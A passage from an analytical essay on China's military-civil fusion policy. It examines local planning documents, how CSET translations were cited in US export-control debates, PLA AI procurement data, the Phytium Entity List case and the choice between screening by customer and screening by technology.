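The chapter still uses the word "fusion" (融合), though without "military-civil" in front of it. The planners want an efficient fusion of "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced industry, with new quality combat forces. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* explains the military term as the integration of emerging technologies with military capabilities. The planners also repeat several tasks from the special plan, such as sharing resources and making military and civilian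 standards compatible.

English readers could miss some of this because EUCLERA's translation of the plan calls the fast track a "channel for military adoption" of civilian technology and translates "fusion" as "integration". The first wording gives the meaning, but it doesn't show that the original contains a set phrase that Chinese officials have long used for fusion.

The shared vocabulary shows that the subject is still on the agenda, but the two labels don't mean the same thing. In Xianning's plan, fusion is a means of building the integrated strategic system. Chapter 56 also covers border defense, mobilization and the welfare of soldiers' families. The drafters may have wanted a broader heading as well as a less provocative one.

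Evidence from outside the five-year plans also suggests that military-civil fusion continued. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* points out that the Communist Party's charter still named fusion as one of the Party's seven strategies after its revision in 2022. Shandong's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. The Qingdao laboratory with the submarine-hunting gliders dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued similar work. In January 2021, Guangdong's planners left the policy out of the main text of their five-year plan but mentioned in an appendix that they would write a separate plan for it.

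The article cites this appendix as evidence that other provinces have their own fusion plans and that an unpublished national one "almost certainly" exists. Xianning officials cite a Hubei five-year plan for military-civil fusion as one of their sources, which supports the first claim. The national plan remains only a reasonable guess. Xianning's plan also fits poorly with a theory of careful concealment, because the revised draft, with "military-civil fusion" in its title, was on a county government's public website. Either the county made a mistake, or nobody had told local officials to avoid the term.

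Some of the other evidence is thin. A commission can keep its office and sign long after its leaders have lost interest, and one renamed laboratory can't represent a whole research system. The argument is also hard to disprove, because if planners who mention fusion are pursuing it and planners who don't are hiding it, no official text could show that the policy had ended. The strongest evidence is continued activity, such as the fund's 99 active investments, and the weakest is the lack of any mention of fusion in official texts.

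Continuity also doesn't mean that fusion has succeeded. K. Tristan Tang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, treats Chapter 56 as the fusion section of the 2026 plan and finds signs of frustration in it. In theory, civilian companies already had full access to military programs in 2019, when the armed forces' newspaper warned that progress was slow or stalling in some regions. In 2025 officials were still trying to improve the procedure for certifying suppliers. Tang reads the new fast track as an exceptional measure, which suggests that obstacles persist. That seems right, because civilian companies would have little need of a special route if the ordinary one worked well.

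## How the documents are used in US debates on export controls and investment

American officials and researchers often bring up military-civil fusion when they discuss limits on trade with China, but a mention of the policy doesn't show that the person had read CSET's translations unless it comes with a footnote to them. Showing that the translations influenced a rule is harder, and would take evidence from the officials who wrote it, such as a reference in the published text.

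### Who cited the translations

The clearest citation is in Weinstein's March 2021 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She worked at CSET and used its English version of the special plan to show that Beijing wanted technology to move in both directions, easier market access for innovative civilian organizations, and more public and private money for fusion. She attributes one point, on sharing defense laboratories' equipment, to the plan but footnotes a 2017 State Council opinion, a minor slip because the plan covers the same subject.

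Weinstein recommended a government working group on military-civil fusion, a public collection of material for checking Chinese partners, Chinese-language help for financial regulators, and better supply-chain audits. She did not use the plan to argue for tighter export controls. She advised against policies aimed at "crippling or changing" Chinese strategies because earlier attempts to force or reward change in China had failed.

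Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai cited the Tianjin summary, which Laskai had helped translate, in their 2021 paper for CNAS. They used Tianjin as an example of fusion developing through local policies, and contrasted this "much messier reality" with Xi's vision of central design. Both citations came from people who worked with CSET, and both supported a more cautious account of fusion than the one in political speeches.

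Some US measures came too early for the special plan's translation to have influenced them. President Trump restricted visas for certain Chinese students and researchers on 29 May 2020, in the order that defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. CSET published its translation of the plan almost four weeks later. The SASTIND guidelines were probably available in English by then, but they are a list of grants for Chinese laboratories and so an unlikely basis for that definition.

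### The argument for wider controls

The usual argument for Washington to screen sales and investments by the technology involved, and not only by the name of the customer, is that China plans to move civilian technology into the PLA. A Chinese civilian company that buys American chips or accepts American money might therefore pass some of the benefit to the military. Captain Farrow, a US Air Force officer, wants the United States to disrupt military-civil fusion by limiting supply chains and sanctioning companies.

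The special plan and the two city plans are good evidence for the claim about China's intentions, which doesn't depend on the old label "military-civil fusion." The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025) reports that a "bigger, bolder, and broader" policy of national strategic integration now guides the same work.

Intentions are weak evidence of results, though. Weinstein cited Chinese experts who thought civilian participation was growing too slowly, partly because companies had to meet secrecy requirements for three years before they could apply for other licenses. Growth had been fast, but from a low base. By PLA figures, the number of private companies qualified for defense contracts rose from just over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300 in about five years. Kania told the same commission in 2023 that fusion was consequential but unlikely to become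 "truly seamless". In *Beyond Fusion*, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024) are less skeptical and think the strategy has already strengthened the PLA.

### Must Chinese companies share technology?

It would be much easier to infer the risk posed by a particular company from China's plans if every company had to share its technology with the military. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence had already made a similar claim that also covered foreign companies in China. The investor Peter Thiel said a constitutional amendment required all research in China to be shared with the PLA.

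Kania and Laskai found no such law. They think Thiel confused China's constitution with the Communist Party's charter, which since 2017 has listed fusion among the strategies for Party members to carry out. China's legislature put a law on fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had made little progress with it by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back, which suggests that companies were not already under a legal duty.

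Broader laws do create some obligations. The National Defense Law of 1997 allows the authorities to pursue anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations", and the National Security Law of 2015 makes companies and citizens responsible for safeguarding national security. Kania and Laskai accept that officials could stretch these clauses to demand technology, but conclude that none of the laws sets up a system of compulsory transfer.

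They also accept that the Party can force a company to comply without a law, but they argue that force works badly as a general method. Although it might get the military one invention, a modern weapon has thousands of suppliers, and officials can't coerce all of them into working together creatively. Companies also find ways to resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it eventually gave them printouts instead of digital files. Didi was dealing with a civilian regulator, so this is only weak evidence that companies would treat the PLA the same way.

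In early 2021, Weinstein warned in Foreign Policy against underestimating fusion. In her testimony, she advised policymakers to watch for signs of progress instead of waiting for the policy to be complete. But most of the Chinese policy tools she described are incentives. One company in Tsinghua University's business group pays no value-added tax on sales of designated military products. A scholarship program supports 2,000 students a year, who must then work in the defense industry for at least five years. Her evidence fits Kania and Laskai's account of how the state gets cooperation. She disagrees with them mostly about how fast the policy will advance.

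Pompeo's statement was wrong about the law. The Chinese state's power to coerce companies without a law justifies some caution, but it applies to a toy maker as much as to a chip designer, so an export official deciding which sales to block needs evidence about what particular companies do.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

The best public evidence comes from contracts. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They classified the notices with a keyword search and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts toward its parent when they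 could identify the parent.

They divided the 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership. The shares in the table's last column are calculated from their totals.

| Supplier | Number | Published contract value | Average contract | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
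| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 26% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 11% |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state firms received most of the money. Someone arguing that fusion is working can cite the number of contracts, and a skeptic can cite their value. The values are incomplete because about a fifth of the notices for companies and over a third of those for research institutions did not include a price.

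Some of the vendors are close to the traditional defense industry. A former deputy director of a state aircraft-design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. The company sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, which has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system, but the expertise behind it came at least partly from the state sector.

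Another company, the drone maker Lingkong, offers a rare view of civilian participation over time. Weinstein's testimony mentions the company, whose chief executive said in 2019 that defense companies were approaching him about working together. Lingkong is almost certainly the company McFaul and colleagues call Lyncon, since the key characters of the Chinese name are the same. Lyncon won three AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

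The study has several limits. It covers only public notices, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual reality, data processing and many kinds of drone. Companies' websites may also leave out ties to the state. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, though the study gives 16%. The researchers say it is unclear whether fusion policy was responsible for the vendors' large role. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, when China's civilian technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

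Kania and Laskai reported a 2019 estimate by Chinese experts that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, up from less than 1% in 2010. This is consistent with the results of the contract study, because China has so many technology companies that a small fraction of them could make up most of the PLA's suppliers. The 2% figure is the better starting point for an exporter worried about an unknown Chinese buyer, who can then adjust it for the buyer's products and partners. The contract study is more useful to someone who wants to know where the PLA gets its software.

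Comparisons with the United States also suggest that fusion is incomplete. China lags behind the US on a measure that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding published in 2025.

### The Phytium case

Phytium, the Tianjin company whose processors the city promoted in its 2018 plan, is a good test of whether a translated document led to a US rule. On 7 April 2021, The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a supercomputer, at a secretive military site in southwest China, that ran on Phytium chips and simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium had designed the chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan had made them. The Post's *U.S. Chip Tech in China's Advanced Arms* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021) reported that the Biden administration was already considering an export ban.

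The next day, the Commerce Department put Phytium and six other supercomputing organizations on the Entity List through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). Sellers now needed a license to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, including ordinary parts, and officials would normally refuse it. The bureau said the seven had bought American goods for activities supporting China's military, its modernization or the country's programs for weapons of mass destruction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo referred to nuclear and hypersonic weapons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

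Neither the rule nor the press release mentions military-civil fusion or the Tianjin plan. The defense publisher Janes made the connection to fusion in *US adds Chinese supercomputing groups to its Entity List*, which describes the listing as the Biden administration's first step against the strategy. That is a reasonable description of the listing's effect, but it doesn't show what persuaded the officials.

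CSET's summary was available in time to inform Phytium's listing, since Kania and Laskai had cited it in January, but it could not have justified the listing on its own. US officials need "specific and articulable facts" about an organization's activities before they list it, and the Tianjin plan shows only that the city government wanted to sell more Phytium processors, not who bought them or what for. The plan might have helped an investigator notice the company, but no public evidence shows that it did.

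The case does support one part of the argument for wider controls. Phytium presented itself as a commercial chip company, so a seller who relied on that description would have missed its military work. Listing Phytium also left a gap in the new controls. Analysts quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) warned that China would find ways around them unless Washington also restricted foreign chip factories that use American tools.

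American companies objected that such controls reduce their profits and encourage China to build its own industry. Tianjin's plan complicates the second objection, because the city was already promoting Phytium as a substitute for foreign processors three years before the listing. The new controls may have strengthened the city's determination.

### Screening by customer or by technology

The Entity List restricts exports by customer, which is a weakness because companies can divide or change owners. The US government listed the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019. Two years later iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to a group that iFlytek executives ultimately controlled. In the study by McFaul and colleagues, iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. An exporter who checked only the name iFlytek could easily have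 missed the connection.

Most of the PLA's newer suppliers are not on any US list. McFaul and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of the vendors and research institutions in their study were not under US sanctions. In a 2021 study, CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA, 8% of which were under US controls. The two studies used different samples, so comparing them can't show whether US restrictions now cover a larger share of suppliers.

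Universities are also hard to sort by name. Fifty-one won at least two contracts, and an Australian research institute's tracker rated 29 of them high or very high risk. The other 22 had lower ratings or none. East China Normal University was rated low risk but won five contracts, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings.

US officials continue to list Chinese companies, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department added a broad range of technology firms over alleged cooperation with the PLA. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented this as a move against fusion in *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025).

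The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, updated in June 2026, also names companies, but its main direct effect is on business with the Pentagon. Congress made fusion a legal category for this list by including "military-civil fusion contributors" in the definition of a Chinese military company. These contributors can include organizations that receive help from SASTIND, so a private laboratory with one of the agency's research grants might qualify if it also did business in the United States. Congress passed the definition about six months after CSET translated the special plan, but the timing alone doesn't show that lawmakers used the translation.

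Outbound investment screening comes closest to what supporters of wider controls want, because it restricts investments according to the technology involved. Treasury Department rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law and extended it to more technologies.

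Unlike exports, American investment might have kept some companies out of sensitive defense projects, a point both sides often overlook. According to Kania and Laskai, companies with foreign investors could not obtain the licenses needed to participate fully in military work. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing, apparently to prove its loyalty. The licensing rule wouldn't have removed the risk, since officials could make exceptions, many suppliers don't need the licenses, and a company could accept American money first and remove its foreign shareholders later.

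Screening by technology makes most sense for items that would give the PLA a large advantage and that a seller can't track after delivery, such as the most advanced chips. It makes less sense to screen everything that Chinese officials have labeled fusion, which has included new drugs and farming. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions on research with Chinese universities could damage American science. The same objection applies to trade if US officials treat every Chinese civilian customer as a likely supplier to the PLA.

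Better targeting depends on public Chinese sources, which may become scarcer. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in May 2023 that Beijing had limited foreign access to some Chinese databases after American think tanks used public data in critical reports. McFaul and colleagues could still collect almost 3,000 military contract notices from 2023 and 2024.
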